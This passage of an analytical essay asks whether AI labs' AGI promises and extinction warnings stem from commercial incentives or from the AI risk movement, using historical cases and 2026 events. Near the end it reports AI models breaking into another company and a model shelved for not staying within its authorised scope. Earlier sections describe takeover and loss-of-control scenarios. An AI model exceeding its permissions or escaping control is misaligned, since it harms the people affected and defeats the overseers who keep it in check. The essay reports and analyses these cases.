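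The most extravagant claims of the period came from a funder, the US Navy. In July 1958 it showed reporters the perceptron, a simple learning program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. The Navy also promised that a machine able to read and write would be ready within about a year, for $100,000.

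These claims can't have won Rosenblatt the Navy's support, because by his own account the Office of Naval Research had begun to support his project a year earlier, in July 1957. The Navy may have wanted to justify the expense or to look modern. Later, Marvin Minsky of MIT co-wrote a book on the limits of simple perceptrons, and for two decades most AI researchers preferred methods based on symbols and rules. Today's chatbots are based on neural networks, of which the perceptron was an early example.

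Minsky was no more cautious than Simon. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001), he said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but by 1982 he called it one of the hardest science had ever taken on. Broken promises made some funders reluctant by the early 1970s, but they did not ruin the field. Haigh points out that membership in the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

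### A warning in *Life* magazine

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot on wheels, contains all five kinds of claim. Minsky tells Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person will exist in three to eight years, and that its powers will be "incalculable" a few months after it reaches genius level. Other researchers ask for fifteen years instead, but agree that such a machine could start a third industrial revolution and end war and poverty. Minsky also says that the Russians are only about three years behind.

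Minsky fears that people may never regain control once computers have it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". He describes machines that design better machines in a spiral that could get out of control. The article adds that a computer in charge of the economy or of nuclear defences might destroy humanity, without malice, if it came to value its own efficiency above its ethical instructions. Most of these warnings could have been published in 2015 with only the vocabulary changed.

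The article is a poor record of what Minsky said, though. He later complained that Darrach had misquoted him, and Darrach got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But the ideas were already in circulation. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing, had discussed machines that improve themselves (Good 1962). He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

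Minsky's warnings are a problem for a simple version of the advocates view, in which such warnings began with the movement, because researchers could think of them without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. They are equally a problem for the incentives view, because Minsky does not seem to have been using the danger to raise money. The Pentagon was paying for most AI research, and in the article he complains that he has warned its officials "again and again" without making them understand.

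### When the funding came under threat

A 1972 conference on the dangers of AI gives a better idea of how money affected such warnings. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs it from archives. Michie brought ten men, mostly AI researchers, to a villa on Lake Como at the Rockefeller Foundation's expense. He asked them in a questionnaire when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". Their list of dangers included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, help for political megalomaniacs and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

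In April 1971, Michie's plan for the meeting covered only threats, and his intended title was "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time the meeting took place, the title referred to "social implications" and the agenda included benefits. Michie had learned in the meantime that Lighthill's report would probably move government money away from his laboratory, and Powell suggests that this threat to his funding influenced the change. At the end, the group signed a statement that AI needed more time to develop, which included no commitment to do anything about the risks.

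McCarthy and Michie also had other motives. McCarthy thought that AI would help people understand the consequences of their policies, which gave him a reason to continue regardless of the budget. Michie wanted to continue the discussion and asked for £4,000 for a two-year study. He also tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants.

In the one early case we can observe of researchers discussing an AI takeover while their funding was at risk, they became more reassuring. The incentives view predicts the opposite if warnings of catastrophe make a technology sound powerful. But Michie was trying to keep the support of a sceptical government, which is a different audience from an investor hoping for a hundredfold return.

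### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, hold conversations and translate between languages. The ministry hoped the computers would make Japan a leader in computing and help an ageing society manage with fewer workers. It spent roughly $400 million.

Rivals quickly copied the promise. Britain announced its own programme in 1983, and the United States started the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response to Japan. Also in 1983, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning Americans that they could lose the industry to Japan. Feigenbaum had helped to found companies that sold AI software, so he stood to gain if the book alarmed its readers. Its argument is much like OpenAI's warnings about China.

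The Japanese project produced some useful research on computers that do many things at once, but no machine that people wanted to buy. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which the project failed, start-ups failed and everyone hurriedly renamed their research. Haigh says all of this had happened by 1989. That slightly overstates the case, since Japan kept funding the project until 1992, but the American market for specialised AI computers had collapsed by then.

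Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is a useful comparison because its promoters made nearly all the claims OpenAI makes, except the warning about extinction. They set a deadline, promised economic transformation and benefits to society, and described a race between nations in which the danger was coming second.

### Self-driving cars and quantum computers

Self-driving car companies can be compared with OpenAI because they had the same investors in the same decade and were often in the same city. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars by 2022. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said he expected more than a million robotaxis within about a year. The president of Lyft predicted that private car ownership would almost entirely end in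 big American cities by 2025.

In 2016, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called self-driving technology "existential" for his company because a competitor that developed it first could offer much cheaper rides. In this industry, the word referred to a firm's survival. Companies also promised to prevent most of the million or more road deaths each year, which they usually blamed on human drivers.

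Uber gave its self-driving unit to a competitor in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. But Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several cities, so the companies that missed their deadlines were working on a real technology.

Makers of quantum computers also announce target dates. IBM said in June 2025 that it would have a large machine able to correct its own errors by 2029. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion that September with a similar goal. Both promise new medicines and materials, and American and Chinese officials describe the field as a race. In January 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang guessed that very useful quantum computers were about twenty years away, and the shares of several quantum companies lost more than a third of their value in a day. The drop is unusually direct evidence that investors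 care about dates, though the shares had become very expensive in the preceding weeks.

Quantum companies do warn that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets. A company can make money from such a warning when it also sells the protection, as IBM does with services that help customers prepare.

Merchant lists the grand stories Musk has attached to his companies. SpaceX's is that people must live on more than one planet, and Musk argued in 2016 that if they stayed on Earth, some disaster would eventually wipe them out. SpaceX did not need AI risk advocates to make this claim. But SpaceX presents its rockets as a way to escape the disaster, whereas an AI company that warns of extinction is usually describing its own product as a possible cause.

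The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Who paid | Kinds of claim | Danger mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Rockefeller Foundation | Abilities | None |
| Simon's forecasts, 1957–60 | Universities and the US military | Abilities and dates, transformation | No takeover or extinction |
| Perceptron, 1958 | US Navy | Abilities and dates | None |
| Minsky and colleagues in *Life*, 1970 | Mostly the Pentagon | All five | Takeover, destruction of humanity |
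| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Japanese government | Abilities and dates, transformation, benefit, rivalry | Losing the race |
| Self-driving cars, from about 2016 | Carmakers, technology firms, venture investors | Abilities and dates, transformation, benefit, rivalry | Human drivers |
| Quantum computers, from about 2016 | Technology firms, venture investors, governments | All five | Broken encryption |

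Every case includes claims about dates or abilities, and nearly every case includes promises of transformation. Claims about rivalry appear wherever a government or a large market is at stake. None of these claims required risk advocates. Warnings that the technology itself might destroy or rule humanity appear only in AI, and before 2000 they came from researchers discussing the distant consequences of their work rather than from an organisation asking for money. I chose the cases because they are well known, so the pattern could be weaker in a proper sample.

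The comparisons are less helpful about AGI in particular, because a robotaxi company had no reason to promise general intelligence. Haigh compares AI with the grand names that vendors gave to business computing, such as the "totally integrated management information system", which was supposed to give every manager all of a firm's information instantly. Most of those names went out of fashion once the products disappointed, but "artificial intelligence" survived decades of failure. He wonders whether science fiction kept the term in use. If so, a company looking for a grand story about computers would have found the idea of a thinking machine more durable than most alternatives, with or without risk advocates.

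### AI companies today

Six present-day companies provide a closer comparison. Four have adopted AGI or superintelligence as a goal, and leaders of the other two have criticised such talk.

| Company | Dated statement | Money | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 2024: Mark Zuckerberg says the long-term goal is to build general intelligence | Its own profits | Advertising |
| SoftBank | June 2024: Masayoshi Son says he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence | Its own investments and borrowing | Investing, telecoms, chip design |
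| Alibaba | February 2025: Eddie Wu calls AGI the main aim of its AI strategy | Its own profits; 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) planned over three years | Online shopping, cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | July 2024: Liang Wenfeng says the company's destination is AGI | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Research, open models, cheap access to them |
| Mistral | April 2024: Arthur Mensch compares AGI talk to creating God, and says he does not believe in it | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion | Open and private models for businesses and governments |
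| Cohere | May 2025: co-founder Nick Frosst says today's technology is not enough to reach AGI | $500 million raised in August 2025, at a valuation of $6.8 billion | Private models for businesses and governments |

Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason for announcing Meta's goal. He told The Verge that stating it was important because many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. Meta later paired the goal with enormous pay offers. Wu spoke in an equally commercial setting. On a call with investors about quarterly results, he said that AGI could affect or partly replace half of world economic output, because wages make up about half of it. Neither man has a history with the risk movement, and Zuckerberg had mocked its fears.

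All four statements describe ambitious goals on a large scale, and Wu's also mentions a very large market, but none warns of extinction. This is roughly what we would expect if rich companies benefit from promising AGI but not from warning of extinction.

DeepSeek fits the incentives view less well than it seems. Liang said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise money, that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, and that it was motivated by curiosity. He had no investors to persuade, though he did have to hire young researchers whom larger companies also wanted. Like Hassabis, he may have wanted to build AGI for its own sake.

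The two sceptics show that a company can raise hundreds of millions of dollars while rejecting AGI. OpenAI's valuation in March 2025 was 44 times Cohere's that August, but OpenAI also had far more customers. Cohere's valuation was about 68 times its annualised revenue in May 2025, which was about $100 million. If revenue had grown by half before the August deal, the multiple would still have been 45, about the same as Anthropic's that March. Small companies often get high multiples, and one pair of deals proves little, but there is no clear sign here that investors penalised Cohere for its scepticism.

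### Copies of OpenAI

The four adopters may be copying OpenAI, in which case they are closer to one independent observation than to four. Merchant thinks most, if not all, new AI companies are reacting to OpenAI, emulating it or feeding off it. High-Flyer announced its plan to pursue AGI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. SoftBank has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors, so when Son promotes superintelligence, he is also promoting SoftBank's investment.

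Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose a company would adopt AGI as its goal with a probability of 80% if the incentives view is true and 40% if it isn't. If four companies adopt the goal independently, the evidence favours the incentives view by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Mistral and Cohere, which did not adopt it, together divide those odds by 9, because the probability of not adopting the goal is 20% if the incentives view is true and 60% if it isn't.

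| Assumption | Combined ratio | Chance of the incentives view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All four adopters decided independently | 16 ÷ 9 = 1.8 | 64% |
| Three copied the first, and would have done so on either view | 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 | 18% |

The same six companies can therefore support either conclusion, depending on who copied whom. A table with more imitators would not help.

The spread of AGI talk by copying still suggests that companies expect it to be useful, since they don't usually imitate a slogan that costs them money. That expectation explains how the rhetoric spread better than it explains how it started.

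Son is the best candidate for an independent case. In February 2017, more than a year before OpenAI's Charter, he told a conference in Barcelona that within thirty years a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000. He said this belief was why he was in such a hurry to raise money for his new investment fund, which was aiming for $100 billion. He had no need to copy OpenAI's forecast of superintelligence, and he was cheerful about the prospect. But he called the event the Singularity, a word from the writers who had inspired the young Yudkowsky, so he was not independent of the ideas around the risk movement.

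Son's other investments also show that companies can make big promises regardless of their technology. He put billions of dollars into WeWork, an office-rental company that filed for bankruptcy in 2023. In its 2019 prospectus, WeWork told investors that its mission was to "elevate the world's consciousness".

### Different customers

Mistral and Cohere may avoid AGI talk because of their customers. Both sell to banks, manufacturers and governments that want to run a model on their own computers and keep their data private. A purchasing manager at a bank wants a predictable product, and a promise to build a new form of intelligence might worry her. The two companies closely resemble the quiet AI industry in the fictional history without risk advocates, where companies talk about savings and reliability.

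They also have less money for computers, and a company that can't afford to train the largest models has good reason to tell customers that they don't need them. When Mensch makes fun of AGI, he is criticising his American competitors. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told The Guardian in 2023 that doomsday warnings were a distraction from present dangers. He was playing down a fear that might have led to restrictions on his own business. Either man may be right, but both have a commercial interest in rejecting AGI, just as Altman has one in promising it.

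Customers can't be the whole explanation, however, because Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses. It has told them that AI might end humanity, and many have bought its models anyway. Mensch and Amodei both need companies to trust their products, yet they talk about the future of AI in almost opposite ways, probably in part because they believe different things.

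## Which claims only the risk advocates supplied

Meta, SoftBank, Alibaba and DeepSeek all adopted AGI or superintelligence as a goal without warning that it might end humanity. The labs with closer ties to the risk movement do give that warning. They also say other things that are unusual for a company, such as that controlling AI is an unsolved technical problem, and OpenAI once promised to help a competitor.

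Most of these ideas are older than the movement. But a 1965 paper can affect what a company says only if someone there has come across its argument, so how each idea reached a lab matters as well as who had it first.

### Extinction and the intelligence explosion

In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers kill almost everyone. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would quickly outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

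In 1965 I. J. Good explained how this might happen fast. Suppose people build a machine that is better than anyone at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but by the 1990s, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

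Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument, Yudkowsky read Vinge, and Bostrom gave the intelligence explosion a chapter in *Superintelligence*, which Altman and Musk both read. The idea had reached OpenAI by January 2016, when Sutskever replied to a warning about open research that had been sent to Musk. The warning linked to a post from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. In his reply, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever summarised the post as a worry about a "hard takeoff", the advocates' term for a very fast intelligence explosion. He used the term as if everyone on the email already knew it, and wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

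A company could easily have promised an intelligence explosion without the risk advocates, because investors would like to own a product that improves itself. Masayoshi Son was excited about the Singularity in 2017 and used it to explain why he was raising money so quickly. It is much harder to see what a company gains by warning that the explosion might kill people.

### Alignment

Norbert Wiener, whose influence McCarthy had hoped to escape with the name "artificial intelligence", described the alignment problem in 1960. He wrote that people who give a goal to a machine they can't easily stop should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

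Wiener only warned about this problem. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote a long proposal for building what he called Friendly AI, but few machine-learning researchers read it. The problem became more respectable in 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about a cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence and asked, for example, how to keep it from knocking over a vase when nobody had told it not to.

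This research soon proved useful for products. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later applied the method to text. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT came out of the same work.

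Companies that sell chatbots need them to follow instructions, so one of them would probably have developed a similar method without the advocates, perhaps later. Alibaba and Mistral also align their models, in the sense of making them helpful and polite. The advocates' claim that nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than people is a different one, and it is of little use in selling chatbots.

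### Getting there first, or helping whoever does

The claim that a careful developer must build AGI before a careless one has an obvious precedent in the Manhattan Project, which physicists urged the American government to start because they feared a German atomic bomb. Altman used the comparison in May 2015, when he asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start “a Manhattan Project for AI”. Yudkowsky's institute had argued since the early 2000s that the first superintelligence had to be friendly, and for years it hoped to build that machine itself.

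Commercial incentives would probably have produced some version of this claim anyway, since challengers usually say they would be better market leaders than the current one. A company can also make the claim about a rival country. In a July 2017 exchange that didn't mention extinction, Musk sent Brockman an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to go from non-profit to for-profit company to government project.

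OpenAI's promise to help a rival is much harder to explain commercially. In its Charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The reasoning resembles the advocates' work on races. In 2013 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a model in which several teams compete to build AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each team would mind another winning. A team that expects to join the winner minds losing less, so it has less reason to take risks. Effective altruists also often use the phrase "value-aligned".

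Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied within an hour, “Sounds fine.” A year later, the draft announcement of OpenAI's for-profit arm repeated the promise and stated that OpenAI would merge with such a project even if this meant “reduced or zero payouts to investors”, which is a strange thing to tell potential investors.

But OpenAI risked little when it made the promise. It was a non-profit with no product, and it would decide for itself which rivals counted as value-aligned. By November 2026 investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, so a 5% chance of having to stop competing and lose all of that would cost shareholders $62.5 billion on average. Anyone who believed Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by 2027 could have argued in 2025 that Anthropic met the two-year condition, but OpenAI showed no sign of offering to help.

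A comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, suggests that the promise survived the October 2025 restructuring along with the rest of the Charter. Euronews (2026) reports that it is missing from the principles OpenAI published the following April. Altman had just compared AGI to the ring of power, which “makes people do crazy things”, and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody controlled it alone. Sharing it with customers is also considerably better for OpenAI's business than giving up on it to help a competitor, as the promise would require.

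### Thresholds and slowing down

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Altman suggested a crude version in November 2015, when he told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that “potentially compromises the safety of humanity”, and that researchers' contracts would refer to the rule.

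Anthropic published the first detailed policy in September 2023, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ARC Evals, a testing group that grew out of Christiano's research centre, helped develop the idea. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Meta, Samsung, Mistral and Cohere, agreed at a government summit in Seoul to set thresholds of their own. Mistral and Cohere had dismissed talk of AGI, so a company evidently doesn't need to believe in AGI to accept thresholds, and a request from a government may be enough.

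OpenAI proposed a more ambitious kind of threshold on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

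perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model that gives the right word a probability of one in eight, taking the geometric mean, has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. OpenAI said it would publish its progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive. But OpenAI also calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, so publishing a low score would advertise the model.

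People have also called for slowing down dangerous technologies without help from AI risk advocates. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the risks. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that people should give up some research on robotics, genetics and nanotechnology because it might make humanity extinct. In February 2023, a month before the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

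| Claim | Early source | How it reached a lab | Could commerce have produced it? | Do firms with weak ties to the advocates make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause extinction | Čapek in fiction, 1920; Turing on loss of control, 1951 | Bostrom's book; Hassabis's talks with Musk | Unlikely | Rarely, and some mock it |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Yes, as a promise of fast progress | SoftBank does |
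| Alignment is an unsolved problem | Wiener, 1960 | Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google | Only the part about obedient products | Mostly in that narrower sense |
| A careful developer must be first | The Manhattan Project; Yudkowsky's institute for AI | Musk and Altman, 2015 | Yes | Often, about China or a monopoly |
| Stop and assist a safer rival | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI wrote it, probably drawing on the advocates' work on races | Very unlikely | No known case |
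| Capability thresholds | Altman's plan for bylaws, 2015; Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Safety researchers | Partly, as ordinary product testing | Yes, since the Seoul summit |
| The industry should slow down | Joy, 2000 | Founders and staff who shared the advocates' fears | Partly, as a way to save money together | Rarely |

### The argument that danger sells

A defender of the strong incentives view could reply to this history that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and that people are more likely to believe a boast that sounds like a confession. On this view, if such warnings help sell AI, companies would eventually have discovered this on their own, and could have taken the details from Čapek's fiction.

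Leaders of some of the companies with the most AI to sell have played down its dangers, which is not what we would expect if danger sold AI in general. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rose in value from $421 billion to about $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. During that time, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord “overhyped” in 2018. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's Kevin Scott, who signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

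According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the danger of AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Altman's own warnings became milder as his company grew. In June 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, “but in the meantime, there'll be great companies”. By November 2023, when his company was selling the most popular chatbot in the world, he no longer thought humanity would go extinct.

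Tobacco and oil companies also played down the hazards of their products. In January 1954, American cigarette makers advertised in more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had forecast global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company told the public that the science was uncertain.

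Unlike a smoker with cancer, a person who might die from superintelligence can't sue, so a fairer comparison is with harms that people say AI has already caused. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* describes lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of psychological manipulation, wrongful death and assisted suicide. OpenAI has not cited those accusations as proof of how persuasive ChatGPT is. Altman instead made an argument that an oil executive could have made about oil. In October 2026 he argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

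Whether a danger helps to sell a product depends on the kind of danger. A model that can break into computers is valuable to anyone who wants to test the security of their own, so a warning about that danger also advertises a useful skill. But a model that might disobey its owner is a worse product, however powerful it is. The claims that came most distinctively from the risk advocates are about this danger of disobedience.

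### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. It said people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Newspapers described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm less than a month after unveiling the model, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The scare may have helped OpenAI raise the money.

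The emails make this less likely. By April 2018, ten months before GPT-2, Altman expected a first round of investment largely from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who did help to lead it. By December 2018, Altman was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. Talks with both were therefore under way before the public heard of GPT-2, although the publicity may still have helped OpenAI get better terms.

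Holding back the model also followed a plan OpenAI had already published. Its Charter said in April 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce how much research OpenAI published, and Sutskever had told Musk the same in 2016. The plan may also have been good for publicity, but OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, and it had released GPT-2 for free by the end of the year.

People could worry about GPT-2 being used for spam without a theory of superintelligence. The GPT-2 case therefore shows that a warning can attract attention to a lab, but it is little help in explaining why labs warn of extinction. OpenAI's most successful launch, ChatGPT in 2022, was also one of its least dramatic. The company introduced it as a research preview and listed its faults, such as confident wrong answers.

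### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model broadly outperformed Anthropic's previous best, which was two months old, and was “strikingly capable” of finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic gave access to 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*.

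Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". In an interview quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it on your head and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He thought some people wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it.

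Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out that Altman had himself signed the statement about extinction, spoken often about existential risk and asked Congress for regulation. He also conceded in the interview that some safety concerns were legitimate and that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release. He seems to have objected more to how Anthropic talked about its caution and who got access than to the caution itself.

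The accusation is still plausible, because the restriction may have cost Anthropic very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a general release would have brought in $500 million a month and the restricted one $50 million. Over three months Anthropic would lose $1.35 billion. Its annualised revenue that summer was about $50 billion, so it would recover the loss if the publicity raised its other sales by 2.7% for a year.

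Outsiders also couldn't check what they were told. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but Neowin notes that nobody could verify this independently at the time. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik objects even to the name. He writes that people in ancient Greece could question a *logos*, or reasoned argument, but simply received a *mythos*. He probably reads too much into a product name, but he is right that a warning nobody can test is an easy way to impress people.

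Mythos is better evidence than GPT-2 for the argument that danger sells, because Anthropic had customers who wanted the model's dangerous capabilities. But it supports only the part of the argument about hacking. A security company with no interest in AGI could have announced the same product in nearly the same words.

### What the founders wrote in private

Brockman wrote “It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies” in his "moral high ground" email to Musk on 31 January 2018, copying Altman and Sutskever. It is the best-known private sentence about AI risk from a frontier lab. A founder who only pretended to worry about extinction would have less reason to mention it in private.

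Brockman still had some reason to tailor his email to Musk, who was OpenAI's most important donor. Nine hours earlier, Musk had written that the lab was on “a path of certain failure relative to Google” and threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Brockman was trying to keep him. He called other institutions' safety work a “fig leaf” and credited Musk with the observation. He also wrote that OpenAI needed to “communicate” that it would not destroy the world in a close race. The email is at least as clear evidence of what Brockman thought would persuade Musk as of what he feared himself.

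A more routine message from that April is better evidence. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who also worked for Musk, sent him an update on the program that played Dota 2. It was improving so fast, she wrote, that people at OpenAI were apparently starting to worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. If they had used danger only as a sales pitch, they would presumably have been delighted by the progress.

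Some people in the AI safety movement think that Altman, at least, was insincere when he voiced their concerns. In their view, he saw early on that effective altruists could give AGI companies a reputation like that of tobacco companies, so he took their money, hired their researchers and repeated their concerns. They think he no longer needed them after ChatGPT made OpenAI powerful.

The emails contain some evidence that sounding worried about AI could be worth a lot of money. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to make OpenAI a for-profit company, Altman told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky was irked by the idea and might give OpenAI a larger sum if it stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not committed to anything.

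Later events fit the account too. OpenAI's mission statement for 2023 said that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The next tax filing, for 2024, omitted "safely". OpenAI was preparing to restructure that year, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the deletion to the restructuring. However, a company facing lawsuits over safety might have wanted to remove the word whatever its managers believed.

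However, Altman's blog post of February 2015 is hard to explain as lip service, because he wrote it before he had an AI company to protect from the movement. Even people who accuse him of lip service tend to accept that he was probably worried to some extent.

The dispute over Altman's sincerity hardly affects the question of where the claims came from. If he repeated the advocates' concerns to keep them friendly, he was less sincere, but the advocates were more important, because he would not have repeated those concerns if the advocates had not existed.

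The suspicion returned in September 2026, when OpenAI appointed Christiano to the board of its non-profit foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company, suggests that the appointment was a PR move, made while people were angry about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also had about six weeks left to add another director who did not sit on the for-profit company's board, a condition of its restructuring. Any independent person could have met that condition, but OpenAI chose a leading researcher on the danger of AI escaping control. If the appointment was a PR move, it was aimed at people who already took the advocates' concerns seriously.

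### Paying to slow down

The pauses of 2026 look like better evidence than statements, which are easy to make. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a “real competitive cost”. It also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

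Both decisions have good commercial explanations. OpenAI's models had broken into another company in July, and a second incident like that could lead to lawsuits, new laws and a much worse reception when OpenAI sells its shares. Business customers also don't want software that exceeds its permissions. Other companies have suspended products after accidents without needing a theory of superintelligence. Uber stopped testing self-driving cars for months after one killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors' robotaxi unit suspended its driverless service after a serious accident in 2023.

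Anthropic's delay is more interesting because Amodei says that no accident prompted it. In an essay published on 30 November, he announced that the company would start *pretraining* its next frontier model (the first and largest stage of training) in January instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security projects, and that it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks substantial, because often only a few months separate the leading American labs. He might extend it if he is not satisfied with the progress, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*

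The delay has a cost, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that it does not affect the products Anthropic already sells. Suppose the new model would earn $2 billion a month in profit, so that losing six weeks costs about $2.8 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. If a theft of its model or a serious accident would reduce that by a fifth, shareholders would lose $300 billion. The delay then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by:

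$2.8 billion ÷ $300 billion = 0.9 percentage points

The profit and the size of the fall are guesses, but the calculation shows why a pause by a rich company is a weaker signal than it seems. A firm with $1.5 trillion to lose should be careful even if its managers care only about the share price. Amodei also announced the delay eleven days after the company finished selling its shares, so he did not have to explain it to people still deciding whether to buy.

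Commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for the calls for everyone to slow down. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays, in September. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that he warned that AI could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it, and that Altman agreed. Uber and General Motors stopped their own cars after accidents but did not campaign for the whole industry to slow down.

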